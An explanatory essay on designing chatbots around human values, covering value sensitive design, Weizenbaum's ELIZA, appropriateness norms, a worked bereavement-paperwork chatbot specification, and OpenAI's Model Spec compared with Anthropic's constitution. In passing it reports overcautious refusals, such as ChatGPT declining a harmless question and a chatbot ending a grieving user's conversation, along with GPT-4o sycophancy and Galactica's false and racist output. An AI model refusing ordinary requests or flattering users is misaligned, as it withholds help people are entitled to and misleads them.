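Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design in the 1990s as a way to consider human values throughout a project. They define values broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The method consists of three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats and revises as it learns. Suppose a university wants a chatbot to help first-year students with statistics.

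In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the chatbot will affect and which values are at stake. Those affected include students, who will use it, and lecturers, who will not use it but will mark work that students did with its help. The team might list autonomy, privacy and fairness, define each, and note where they could conflict.

In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys, measurements of behaviour and experiments to find out what these people think and do. It might learn that students want hints early in the term and complete answers the night before a deadline.

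In the technical investigation, the team examines how particular features support or hinder the values. A chatbot that shows the full solution by default makes it harder for students to work things out themselves. A log that lecturers can read may help them teach but reduce students' privacy.

Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) describe "value dams and flows", one of the techniques practitioners have devised for turning findings into decisions, in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design*. Designers drop any option that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose (a dam) and favour options that many people welcome (a flow). For example, the team would drop a feature that lets lecturers read students' conversations if eight students in a hundred strongly objected to it, and would build practice quizzes if seventy wanted them.

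The method leaves much to the team's judgement, and researchers are still trying to make it more systematic. CAIS's *Designing Value Sensitive AI* (2026) describes one attempt, a paper by Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer that sets out a clearer process for AI developers.

### From autonomy to a test

A value such as autonomy is too vague for an engineer to build or a tester to check. In 2013 van de Poel proposed a three-level hierarchy for translating values into design requirements. Values are at the top. Norms are in the middle and state what the design should achieve or avoid for the sake of a value. Design requirements are at the bottom and are specific enough to test. One of his examples was housing for laying hens, where the value is animal welfare, a norm is that hens have enough living space, and a requirement gives the minimum floor area per hen. Each level makes the one above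 it more specific and gives the reason for the one below it.

For the statistics chatbot, the team might define autonomy as students' ability to do their own thinking and choose how much help they get. It could then derive the following norms and requirements.

| Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot leaves the reasoning to students unless they ask for a full solution | The first reply to a practice problem gives a hint or a question, without the final answer, at least 95% of the time | Send 400 practice problems in students' own wording and count the replies |
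| Students decide how much help they get | A student can obtain a full worked solution with one request and can change the default setting | Ask 50 students to do both; at least 48 succeed within a minute |
| Students can manage without the chatbot | After six weeks, students with access score at most two marks in a hundred below students without it on an unaided exam | Give access to a random half of the class and compare average marks |

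The team has to be careful even with the simplest of these tests. A chatbot that gives hints exactly 95% of the time will do so in about 380 of 400 trials, but chance will push the count somewhat above or below that. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is higher than 95%, the team should look for about 388 trials with hints. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 95% would reach that number less than one time in twenty.

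It is harder to tell whether the requirements express the value. Another team could take autonomy to mean respecting what students ask for, and require the chatbot to give the full answer immediately. Both teams could trace their requirement back to "autonomy", yet each team's chatbot would fail the other's test. Writing out the hierarchy doesn't determine which team is right, but it lets students and lecturers see the disagreement and challenge a particular step.

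Counting hints shows whether the chatbot does what its designers planned. Only the exam gives evidence of whether students who use the chatbot can still think for themselves, and students can't take it until they have used the chatbot for weeks.

### Versions for chatbots

In *Ethical Design of Conversational Agents*, Wambsganss, Höch and colleagues (2021) set out to give designers more concrete guidance than the OECD's AI principles. They analysed 87 papers and interviewed eleven people who had used chatbots, eight of them students. From these they derived 14 design principles, such as checking training data for bias, collecting only the data that the task requires, and making the chatbot usable for people of different ages and languages.

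Ten experts, eight of them researchers, then rated the principles from 1 to 5. Average scores for relevance ranged from 3.8 to 4.9, with accessibility the highest. Keeping detailed logs for accountability was less popular, scoring 3.3 for usefulness, and one expert remarked that users would feel supervised. The experts disagreed most about official certificates, which some thought reassuring and others potentially deceptive.

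These ratings show that the experts mostly liked the principles. Wambsganss and colleagues did not build a chatbot with them, so the study cannot show that the principles make chatbots better. Several of the principles also concern how users perceive the chatbot. One is to add an indicator in the chat that signals compliance with democratic and moral values, so that users see the chatbot as fairer, but a company could add such an indicator to an unfair chatbot.

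Bergman and colleagues offer a framework for researchers deciding whether and how to release a conversational model they have trained. Its eight elements are the intended use, the audience, the impact the researchers can imagine, the impact they can measure, the views of outsiders, policies on access, openness about the model, and ways to learn from feedback. The paper applies the framework to two hypothetical cases. In one, researchers publish a model for others to build on, and might grant access only on request. In the other, they put a demonstration on a website, where they can limit the number of users, set a minimum age and withdraw access if they discover a new danger. Bergman and colleagues describe their paper as theoretical and did not try the framework on a real release.

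The most thorough trial tested a method for designing chatbots together with the people who will use them. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2024) divides a workshop into three activities. In each, the chatbot's developers and a group of users or other outsiders work separately, then combine their results.

1. The developers list what the technology can do, using metaphors where necessary, while the outsiders write short scenarios about how they would like to use the chatbot and why. Together they match capabilities to scenarios.
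2. The outsiders identify and rank the values behind the scenarios, while the developers draft requirements. The whole group then applies dams and flows to agree on a list.
3. Each group drafts conversations for the chatbot. They act these out, discuss the differences in content, tone and personality, and keep the transcript as a prototype.

The 2024 version of the paper proposed an evaluation in which an independent designer would write a script from the same brief without the framework, and the chatbot's intended users would rate how well each script expressed their own values and those from the workshop. In the journal version, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2025) report on workshops, interviews and a comparative survey. They found that the framework made developers more sensitive to values, gave users more influence, improved collaboration and produced prototypes that embodied the chosen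 values.

This is better evidence than expert approval because it includes a comparison. But it concerns prototypes and people's opinions of the process. A user who approves of a script may still be worse off after six months with the chatbot. The drafted conversations suit chatbots that follow a script, but developers of a chatbot based on a language model cannot write its replies in advance and would have to turn the transcript into training examples or instructions. Sadek and colleagues left the effect of such models to future research.

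France's national pilot committee for digital ethics gave similar advice in a 2021 opinion on conversational agents, which recommended "ethics by design". Designers should examine each technical choice that could create an ethical tension, look for a technical way to reduce the tension, and evaluate that solution in realistic conditions. For the assistant's memory, this would mean testing it in households that share a device before releasing it. The opinion reports no measured results, though a company that followed it would have to produce some.

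The engineering association IEEE published its standard IEEE 7000 in the same year. It describes a process for any kind of system, in which a team studies the context of use, gathers values from the people affected, ranks them, derives requirements and records its reasoning. A team can conform by following this process, so conformity is evidence of how the team worked, and its chatbot could still turn out badly. Like the French opinion, the standard offers guidance and does not test whether the process improves chatbots.

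### Criticisms and replies

Johnson and Verdicchio cite Borning and Muller's criticism that value sensitive design tends to treat values as universal. Even politeness varies between languages. Bergman and colleagues note that "please" makes an English request polite, whereas Japanese speakers have to consider social rank, and Arabic speakers may find the word awkward between close friends. The usual reply is to ask the people concerned about their values, as Sadek and colleagues do, instead of starting from a list. This works reasonably well for the statistics chatbot, whose users are all at one university, but badly for a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users. No workshop could represent them, and if a small minority's strong objection is enough to block a feature, few features would be approved.

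Asking people what they value also has a limit that better sampling cannot remove, because people can value things that are not worth valuing. A team that defines values as whatever its participants consider important could design a chatbot around a prejudice they share. Van de Poel avoids this in theory by distinguishing what people value from what they have good reason to value, but somebody then has to judge the reasons. Wambsganss and colleagues checked what their interviewees wanted against the OECD's principles. That is a sensible compromise, though it brings back the general list that critics objected to.

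Values also conflict, and the method does not rank them. Bergman and colleagues imagine a companion chatbot for lonely people. Its makers could improve it by recording intimate conversations, but this would reduce users' privacy. The chatbot might comfort millions of people and harm a handful, which an ethicist who adds up benefits will judge differently from one who puts rights first. It could also tell people what they most want to hear, which respects their choices but may feed an addiction. Defenders of the method reply that conflicts exist whether or not a team notices them, and that a team that notices one can sometimes design around it. The statistics chatbot gives hints by default and full solutions on request, so users get both guidance and freedom. Bergman and colleagues similarly suggest defaults that make the better choice easier. But some conflicts have no such solution, and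 Sadek and colleagues concede that their framework does not fully deal with them or with differences in power between participants.

The most serious criticism is that there is little evidence that value sensitive design leads to better products. Sadek and colleagues say they struggled throughout their project because there is no standard measure of whether a product embodies a value. They found only one earlier study that had explicitly assessed value-sensitivity, and its researchers filled in the assessment themselves. Chatbot developers may also make little use of the methods. Sadek and colleagues cite earlier research that found that developers mostly follow their own processes by trial and error. Plenty of advice is available, since one survey counted more than 300 guidelines for voice interfaces alone.

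Defenders of the method can reply that a lack of trials is not evidence of failure, and that the comparative survey of 2025 was favourable. They can also argue that a team that had written down honesty as a value and derived a requirement from it would plausibly have had the release test for sycophancy that OpenAI lacked. This argument benefits from hindsight, because the team would have had to recognise flattery as a threat to honesty in advance. A fairer trial would give two teams the same brief and underlying model, have only one of them use the method, and randomly assign users to the resulting chatbots for several months.

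## The view that the purpose must be settled before building

Value sensitive design usually begins after somebody has decided to build a chatbot and given the team a brief. Some people think that earlier decision matters most. They want makers to settle what a chatbot is for, and whether a machine should do the job at all, before anyone designs it. Otherwise, they argue, nobody can say what the chatbot ought to talk about or whether it has succeeded.

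### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s to study conversation between people and machines. The program searched a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged the sentence using rules attached to those keywords. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared the program to a foreigner who catches only "I am" in the sentence "I am very unhappy these days" and replies, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without needing to know what "unhappy" means. If ELIZA found no keyword, it returned to something the person had typed earlier or used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

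Weizenbaum called a set of keywords and rules a script. His best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats patients' statements back to them. He chose this role because it hid how little the program knew. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking rather than that he knows nothing about boats.

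Weizenbaum (1966) reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary knew it was a program because she had watched him work on it, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum took her request as evidence that the program kept up an illusion of understanding. She may simply not have wanted her employer to read what she typed, so the anecdote is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes a later passage in which he recalled being startled at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR.

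Weizenbaum's 1967 paper also contains an early example of a designer changing a chatbot's purpose. One of DOCTOR's main aims was to keep the conversation going, even if it had to conceal its misunderstandings. Weizenbaum decided that this aim had to change, and wrote a script for a new version of ELIZA that did calculations and revealed what it had failed to understand. When a user gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle, and when the user said no, it suggested a sphere. Both scripts relied on similar keyword rules, but a reply like "Tell me about balls", which would have suited DOCTOR, would have been useless for calculation. Weizenbaum concluded that people understand one another only "to within acceptable tolerances", and that what is acceptable depends on the purpose of the conversation.

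### Tasks to keep from computers

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could perform them. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his view that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become. The University of St Andrews lecture notes *What computers shouldn't do* give law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples. They add that he was especially worried about large programs whose particular decisions nobody could explain.

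In 1967 Weizenbaum wrote only that therapy was not his field and that technical problems would delay machine therapists for a very long time. By 1976 he objected to them regardless of the state of the technology. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had reviewed Weizenbaum's book and could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, but harms the patient. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as objects, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". He saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but thought its intelligence would remain alien to some human concerns because it would not have grown up among people as a person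 does.

McCarthy's challenge still has force. Weizenbaum feared that machine therapy "necessarily" damages patients' view of themselves, but his reply to McCarthy contains no evidence from patients. If patients left such therapy feeling better and no less human, he would have to rely on his claim that it harms culture, which is much harder to test. He also proposed rejecting any project that ought to disgust every civilised person, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer. The education writer Stephen Downes accepts that science should have moral constraints but finds this part of the argument weaker. Disgust is an unreliable guide here, because researchers have since connected computers to the brains of paralysed people to help them communicate.

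Weizenbaum was right to separate whether a machine can do something from whether it should. A company that has built a capable chatbot and attracted users has strong reasons to avoid the second question. Someone who asks it before building can write down which tasks to exclude and why, and those reasons can still apply when the technology improves.

### Why open-ended conversation is an incomplete goal

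In *Appropriateness is all you need!*, Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023) argue that it is not reasonable to aim for a chatbot that talks about anything just because people can. What people may say to each other depends on their relationship, what they already know about each other, who else is present and the manners of the place. A doctor may ask a stranger about his bowels during an appointment but not at a bus stop. A designer who copies only the range of human conversation leaves out the norms that limit it.

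This argument doesn't show that a chatbot must keep to a narrow subject. A well-mannered person can discuss almost anything, so a general-purpose chatbot might do the same if it knew the norms. But many norms come with a role, such as doctor, colleague or friend, and a general-purpose chatbot has no settled role from which to derive them.

Kempt and colleagues sort the norms into three kinds of appropriateness.

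- **Technical-discursive appropriateness** concerns the conduct of a discussion. A chatbot should not contradict itself, and it should give reasons for its claims and admit when it is uncertain.
- **Social appropriateness** varies with culture and relationship. "How are you?" is part of a greeting in much of the United States, whereas Germans usually ask only if they want to know.
- **Moral appropriateness** covers what every participant owes the others. It forbids lying and exploiting someone's weaknesses, and also requires some positive responses, such as objecting to a racist remark.

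They contrast these norms with safety, which they say developers had treated as the main or only moral standard for chatbots. Google, for example, trained its chatbot LaMDA to be sensible, specific, interesting and grounded in sources, but a chatbot could meet all those standards while using slurs. Only the safety rules, which covered harm, discrimination and misinformation, addressed what LaMDA should not say.

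One of their objections is that a tool can only be called safe in relation to a purpose. A hammer is safe for driving nails, even though someone could use it to commit murder. If a chatbot's purpose is conversation about everything, it is unclear which requests count as misuse. Suppose a user asks for an account of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol in the voice of a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory. A novelist or a propagandist could make the same request. The makers of a writing tool for novelists could reasonably allow it, and the makers of a homework helper for ten-year-olds could reasonably refuse it, but the makers of a chatbot for everyone have no such basis for deciding.

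Developers can respond by forbidding more topics, but this makes a chatbot bland. Kempt and colleagues report that ChatGPT would not state the religion of a hypothetical first Jewish president of the United States. Developers also cannot use safety to choose between two harmless replies. If a user says she is grieving for her grandmother and the chatbot ends the conversation, it has said nothing dangerous, but people would blame a human who did the same.

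Their examples come from the first months of ChatGPT, and developers have since adopted written principles that require much more than safety. But the logical point holds, because a reply can be harmless and still be wrong for the person who receives it.

Kempt and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness has its own weakness. Almost anything can be appropriate in fiction, so a user can invent a story in which a forbidden reply fits. They therefore add three requirements. First, a chatbot should have a default role that is made for a chatbot and doesn't imitate a human one. Second, the remaining risks should be ones that people could reasonably accept, with stricter limits for more widely used products. Third, the chatbot's behaviour should match its goal, so people must first agree on that goal. They worry that if general-purpose chatbots have no clear use, companies' commercial goals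 will take its place.

They propose testing for appropriateness with challenge sets, an idea from machine translation, where researchers write sentences by hand to expose particular weaknesses. A challenge set for a chatbot would include messages to which a safe reply could still be inappropriate. They did not build one, and somebody would have to decide which replies pass, which is easier when the chatbot has a definite job.

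### Norms for different domains

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, give a method for deriving the norms. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is a joint activity with an aim. Grice thought cooperative speakers say as much as the aim requires, say what they have evidence for, stay relevant and speak clearly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that these rules require different things in different domains, so a designer should first establish what people in a domain are trying to achieve together.

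Scientists try to explain, predict or control what happens in the world, so a chatbot that helps them should fit its claims to the evidence, keep them consistent and distinguish fact from opinion. Meta's scientific chatbot Galactica did not meet these norms. Meta withdrew the public demonstration in November 2022, after three days, because the chatbot could produce false, racist and sexist text.

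In storytelling, people want originality and self-expression, and truth matters much less. If a user asks about a drug that stops ageing, a scientific assistant should reply that nobody has shown that any drug does this, while a storytelling assistant may invent the drug, its side effects and the company that hides them. Creative freedom still does not excuse content such as the sexual stories about children that players of the game *AI Dungeon* drew from its chatbot.

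Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider which kinds of statement are appropriate for a chatbot. Promises don't suit a program that cannot keep them or remember making them. "I'm so angry right now" expresses a feeling that the chatbot may not have. Both are acceptable as role-play in a story. They suggest that a therapy chatbot might justifiably say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the makers are open about what the patient is talking to.

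Their method only partly supports the view that makers must settle the purpose in advance. A general-purpose assistant could often work out from the conversation whether the user wants a fact or a story, or it could ask, and then apply the appropriate norms. But some conversations mix domains, as political satire does, and some users don't make their aim clear. A maker also has to decide in advance what data the chatbot keeps and which outside systems it can operate, because the chatbot can't settle these by inference from the conversation.

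### Whether it should be a chatbot

A team can settle its purpose and still choose the wrong kind of product. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that conversation is not a neutral way to offer AI. A search engine returns several sources for a user to compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer. A spreadsheet shows the formulas behind its results, but a chatbot often presents a conclusion without the steps. Because the exchange resembles a cooperative conversation, users may not think to challenge the reply. Citations can make this worse if they persuade users that the chatbot has already checked the answer.

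Ghosh and colleagues also blame chatbots for similar answers across companies, for lost jobs and for data centres' use of water and electricity. These complaints are less directly about conversation, because a set of menus running on the same language model would give much the same answers and could use as much electricity. They separate harms caused by the model, the interface and large-scale deployment, and only the interface harms count specifically against conversation.

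They propose four alternatives, which makers and governments could combine:

1. Developers can build tools that people operate without conversation, using sliders, simulations or structured queries. Google's NotebookLM, for instance, organises work around documents that the user uploads, and Anthropic's Claude Design lets people edit a generated design directly.
2. They can put AI into existing software as separate components with defined inputs and outputs, so that users can inspect each component and replace a bad one.
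3. Where they do build chatbots, they can offer several perspectives on a disputed question and show sources and reasons.
4. Governments can favour task-specific systems when they buy software, fund open models, and protect workers and the environment.

The paper reports no experiment comparing chatbots with these alternatives. Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation helps some disabled people, language learners and people who struggle with ordinary interfaces, but they object to using chat for nearly everything. The makers of a particular product therefore still have to ask what users would gain from conversation that a form or a web page would not give them.

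### From a purpose to a specification

*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes how an organisation might plan a chatbot. Its owner and business staff agree on an overall purpose, such as customer service, and on the viewpoint from which the chatbot speaks. They choose its tone and name, decide whether it leads the conversation or waits for questions, and write short accounts of how people will use it. They then check whether any of these choices is unethical or offensive.

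Next, they collect "ethical user stories" from the people concerned. In one example, an Indigenous customer wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a testable requirement that every response come with a choice of languages, including an Indigenous one. Developers can later trace the requirement back to the person who asked for it.

The plan has some gaps. It assumes from the start that the product will be a chatbot, although the researchers' wider catalogue of 63 practices includes assessing whether AI is suitable. It has no list of tasks to refuse. Performance measures appear only at the monitoring stage, after release, and Lu and colleagues warn that these measures may be missing or wrong. The case study shows where each practice would fit but does not test whether the resulting chatbot is better.

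A fuller procedure would have seven steps.

1. **Users and others affected.** Say who will use the chatbot, in what circumstances, and who could suffer from its mistakes without ever using it.
2. **Task.** State what users should be able to get done, and why conversation would help them do it.
3. **Excluded tasks.** List requests that users will probably make and the chatbot should decline, with a reason for each and somewhere else to send the user.
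4. **Role and tone.** Choose a role that fits the task, and derive from it what the chatbot may say about itself, what it may promise and when it may start a conversation.
5. **Measure of success.** Choose a result that matters to users and compare it with what they achieve now.
6. **Signs of failure.** List what should worry the makers even if the measure of success looks good.
7. **Conditions for withdrawal.** Set thresholds for switching the chatbot off, name the person who decides, and say what users will have instead.

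The order matters because each step limits the next. Companies are most likely to go wrong when defining success, since their software already counts visits and minutes. An essay from OpenLab, University of Chile, raises the question of whether a person opening a wellbeing chatbot ten times a day is a success or a sign that the chatbot should have referred them elsewhere. The answer depends on what the chatbot is for.

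### A chatbot for paperwork after a death

Suppose a city council wants to help people with the paperwork that follows a death. Relatives may have to notify a dozen organisations, each with its own form, while they are sleeping badly and struggling to concentrate. The council currently gives them a printed checklist and a telephone number.

A chatbot could help because people can describe their situation ("Mum had a small pension from the post office, and I think there was a car loan") without knowing which form they need. But conversation is a poor way to keep track of the remaining steps. The council therefore plans a web checklist with a chat box beside it, and makes sure that people can complete every step without the chat box. It writes the following specification.

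| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Users | Adults handling the affairs of someone who has died, including people who read English poorly or use a screen reader |
| Others affected | Other heirs, whom a user might mislead; people named in the private papers that users upload; staff who receive the forms |
| Task | Find out which organisations the user must notify, list them with deadlines, and draft letters and forms for the user to check |
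| Excluded tasks | Advice on disputed wills or tax; grief counselling; writing in the voice of the dead person; selling or recommending products; sending anything without the user's approval |
| Role and tone | A patient clerk that identifies itself as a program, asks one question at a time and contacts users only about deadlines |
| Measure of success | The share of users who miss a deadline within six months falls from 20%, the figure with the printed checklist, to 10% |
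| Signs of failure | Users return often after finishing their paperwork; organisations send letters back; other heirs complain; users stop telephoning when they need a person |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Stop drafting if staff find six or more serious errors in a monthly sample of 200 documents; stop sending at once if anything goes out without approval; close the chatbot if missed deadlines do not fall |

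The head of the registry office, who did not commission the chatbot, decides whether to withdraw it. If the chatbot is withdrawn, users can download their checklists and the telephone line stays open.

The council has a different reason for each exclusion. Disputed wills set the user against other heirs, and a mistake can be expensive. The council has no clinicians to supervise counselling. Writing in the dead person's voice is closest to Weizenbaum's concern, because a chatbot with a mother's letters might do it very well. The council can reasonably decide that people who came to close a bank account should not encounter an imitation of their mother, without claiming that the users who would welcome one are wrong.

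The chatbot still has to respond to grief. If a widow writes that she can't face opening her husband's post, the chatbot should acknowledge this, tell her which letters can wait, offer the number of a bereavement helpline and save her place in the checklist. Ending the conversation because counselling is excluded would repeat the failure that Kempt and colleagues describe.

The role also determines smaller choices of wording. "I'm sorry for your loss" is a conventional phrase that a clerk would use, and it does little harm once the user knows they are talking to a program, but "I know exactly how you feel" is false. The chatbot should not promise that the bank will stop a payment, because only the bank can stop it. It can tell the user when to expect a reply and whom to ring if none comes.

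To measure success, the council offers the chatbot to a random half of the people who register a death and gives the others the printed checklist. With about 200 people in each group, it has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed deadlines from 20% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The council chose the limit of six errors in a similar way. A sample of 200 documents will reach that limit less than 2% of the time if the chatbot makes serious errors in 1% of documents, and about 94% of the time if it makes them in 5%.

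Before release, the team writes a challenge set. One message repeats an earlier question in different words to test whether the chatbot contradicts itself. In another, a user explains that their family's custom is not to say a dead person's name, so the chatbot should write "your father" from then on. In a third, a man asks how to empty his father's account before his sister finds out. Describing only the bank's procedures might break no safety rule, but a morally appropriate reply would tell him that the money belongs to the estate and that his sister may have a right to part of it.

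### Purposes discovered through use

Critics object that makers often learn what a chatbot is for only after people start using it. Weizenbaum built ELIZA for research on conversation, but people confided in it. The OpenLab essay describes a chatbot that encouraged customers of Permobil, a Swedish wheelchair manufacturer, to do exercises to prevent pressure sores. Most users found it helpful, but relatively few wanted to use it every day. If the company had fixed daily use as its measure of success, it would have judged a useful product a failure.

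Supporters of specification can reply that a purpose may change as long as somebody decides to change it. Weizenbaum himself recommended starting with a modest script and letting it grow with experience. Lu and colleagues likewise expect developers to add new uses after monitoring conversations. If many users of the council's chatbot began pasting in letters from debt collectors, the council could work out who might suffer from bad debt advice and how to test for it, and then add debt advice to the chatbot's task. It could also refer these users to a debt charity. Without a specification, the chatbot might start giving debt advice before anyone at the council had considered whether it should.

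This reply is convincing when the surprises are small, but less so for a technology so new that users discover most of its uses, since the first specification would be largely guesswork. A company can also rewrite its specification to approve whatever turns out to be profitable, so the reply depends heavily on whether a stated purpose constrains anyone once the product is in use.

### What narrow purposes cost

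The other objection is that building only narrow chatbots would forgo large benefits. After finishing the letter to the bank, the widow may want help with a eulogy, with explaining the death to a grandchild, or with cooking for one. A general-purpose assistant can help with all of these. Nobody is likely to fund a separate chatbot for each, especially for rare problems or languages with few speakers. Across hundreds of millions of users, the unplanned uses could be worth more in total than the planned ones.

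A purpose need not be a single task. Kempt and colleagues ask for a default role, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's norms could guide one assistant through several domains. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could still state whom it serves, what it will refuse, how it presents itself and what would lead the maker to withdraw it. Success would be hardest to specify, because such an assistant has no measure equivalent to the council's missed deadlines.

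The widow loses little from the council's own limits, because she can open a general-purpose assistant in another window. For the same reason, the limits do little to protect her if she wants a machine to counsel her or to write as her husband. She would lose much more if every maker accepted such narrow limits, because she would have no general-purpose assistant to turn to. The case for settling a detailed purpose first is therefore strongest for an organisation like the council, which knows who its users are and how a mistake would harm them.

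## The view that general-purpose assistants should be corrected after release

The makers of a general-purpose assistant do not plan for most of the things people ask of it, such as help with a widow's eulogy. Defenders of such assistants think developers should test a new model for serious dangers, release it, watch how it affects the people who use it, and correct what goes wrong. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

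### Why developers wait for evidence from use

OpenAI's main reason, given in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that real use includes many rare situations that appear only at scale, and no training process can cover them all. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but it will appear about 1,000 times a day in an assistant that holds 100 million daily conversations. Testers also cannot speed up effects that take months, such as a user gradually losing contact with friends.

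Training also produces behaviour nobody planned, as Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, acknowledged in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. For instance, a model trained to comfort the bereaved might also comfort a man who has just described his plan to cheat his sister.

Correction can be quick when it works. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated log of changes, in June 2025 the company released a version of its o4-mini model meant to give answers of a better length. Within a week its monitoring software detected a rise in flagged content, and the company began restoring the earlier version. This kind of monitoring probably works best for faults that software can recognise in a single reply.

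Defenders also argue that makers can state their values as general principles and revise them, without listing every task. OpenAI compares this to a legal system, in which a constitution supplies principles and later rulings settle unforeseen cases. It argues that even a highly intelligent model needs more than the instruction to be helpful and safe, because people disagree about what is helpful and safe, intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make, and such a short rule would give the public nothing specific to dispute.

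### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, identified the difficulty behind this disagreement in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought cars' most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When congestion and exhaust fumes became obvious, cities already depended on cars.

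People who want to settle a chatbot's purpose first worry most about the late stage, so they want makers to take the important decisions while these are still easy to change, and to choose a job narrow enough that they can foresee most of its effects. The council, for example, could predict that a missed deadline would cost a bereaved family money. Defenders of general-purpose assistants worry most about the early stage, when they think a detailed plan would consist mostly of guesses. They want developers to gather evidence from real use and keep the product easy to change.

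Collingridge had little faith in forecasts, which puts him closer to the defenders of general-purpose assistants. But he wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than release a technology and hope to repair it. He also wanted them to avoid depending on technologies that would be hard to change.

Chatbots meet this standard in one respect, since a company can restore an earlier model in about a day, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update. The effects on users are harder to reverse. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study which found that some people grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality. A developer who accepted Collingridge's argument would therefore be more cautious about introducing a warm personality with a long memory than about introducing a new table format, because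 people grow attached to the personality and the developer then can't correct it without hurting some of them.

### How written principles replace a narrow purpose

OpenAI sets out its principles in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override the "root" rules, which forbid helping to build weapons, for example. OpenAI's own system-level instructions rank next, followed by those of developers (here, the businesses that build products on its models) and then those of users. Guidelines come last, and the model can set them aside if the context suggests it should. For example, a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 revision with its predecessor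 and found this ranking essentially unchanged.

Under this arrangement, an assistant still gets a purpose, but later and from someone else. If the council built its chatbot on an OpenAI model, it would list the tasks it excludes in developer instructions, and the model should then decline to give tax advice even if a user insisted. When the widow opens ChatGPT directly, her request sets the purpose.

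The principles serve part of the purpose of the council's specification, but they include no measure of success for users and no threshold at which OpenAI would withdraw the product. OpenAI gives three criteria for the success of the Spec itself, but the Spec could meet all three even if ChatGPT's users became lonelier. The criteria are that people can predict a model's behaviour from the Spec, that staff can use it to design tests and make decisions, and that the company can revise it without making it unstable.

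General principles also have to guide a model when they conflict with each other. Mowshowitz complains that several principles already support the answers in many of the Spec's new examples, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. This is a serious weakness in a document that has to replace a list of tasks, because general principles help least in hard cases.

### Claude's constitution and the Model Spec

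Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

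| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests | GPT should attend to the circumstances of the people it affects, and consider what a user might think after reflection |
| Dependence | Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection; Claude can give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it | GPT should avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, under a section that OpenAI added in October 2025 |
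| Engagement | Claude should be engaging only as a trusted friend is, because the time spent is worthwhile | OpenAI undertakes to train for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the product that does not benefit them |
| Autonomy | Claude should respect decisions that are the user's own to make, including ones it would advise against | GPT can point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but should leave the decision to the user |
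| Use in training | Claude generates training material from the document | OpenAI trains models towards the Spec by several techniques and tests them against it |

Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to treat users in much the same way, but differ more in how they try to achieve this. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and explains its reasons at length so that Claude can apply them to new cases. OpenAI says the Spec is primarily for people, including its own employees, outside developers and policymakers. Through deliberative alignment, one of OpenAI's training techniques, a model learns the text of written rules and how to reason about them before it answers. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision increased this difference. He regrets that OpenAI removed passages about kindness, curiosity and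 loving humanity, which it treated as guidance on style.

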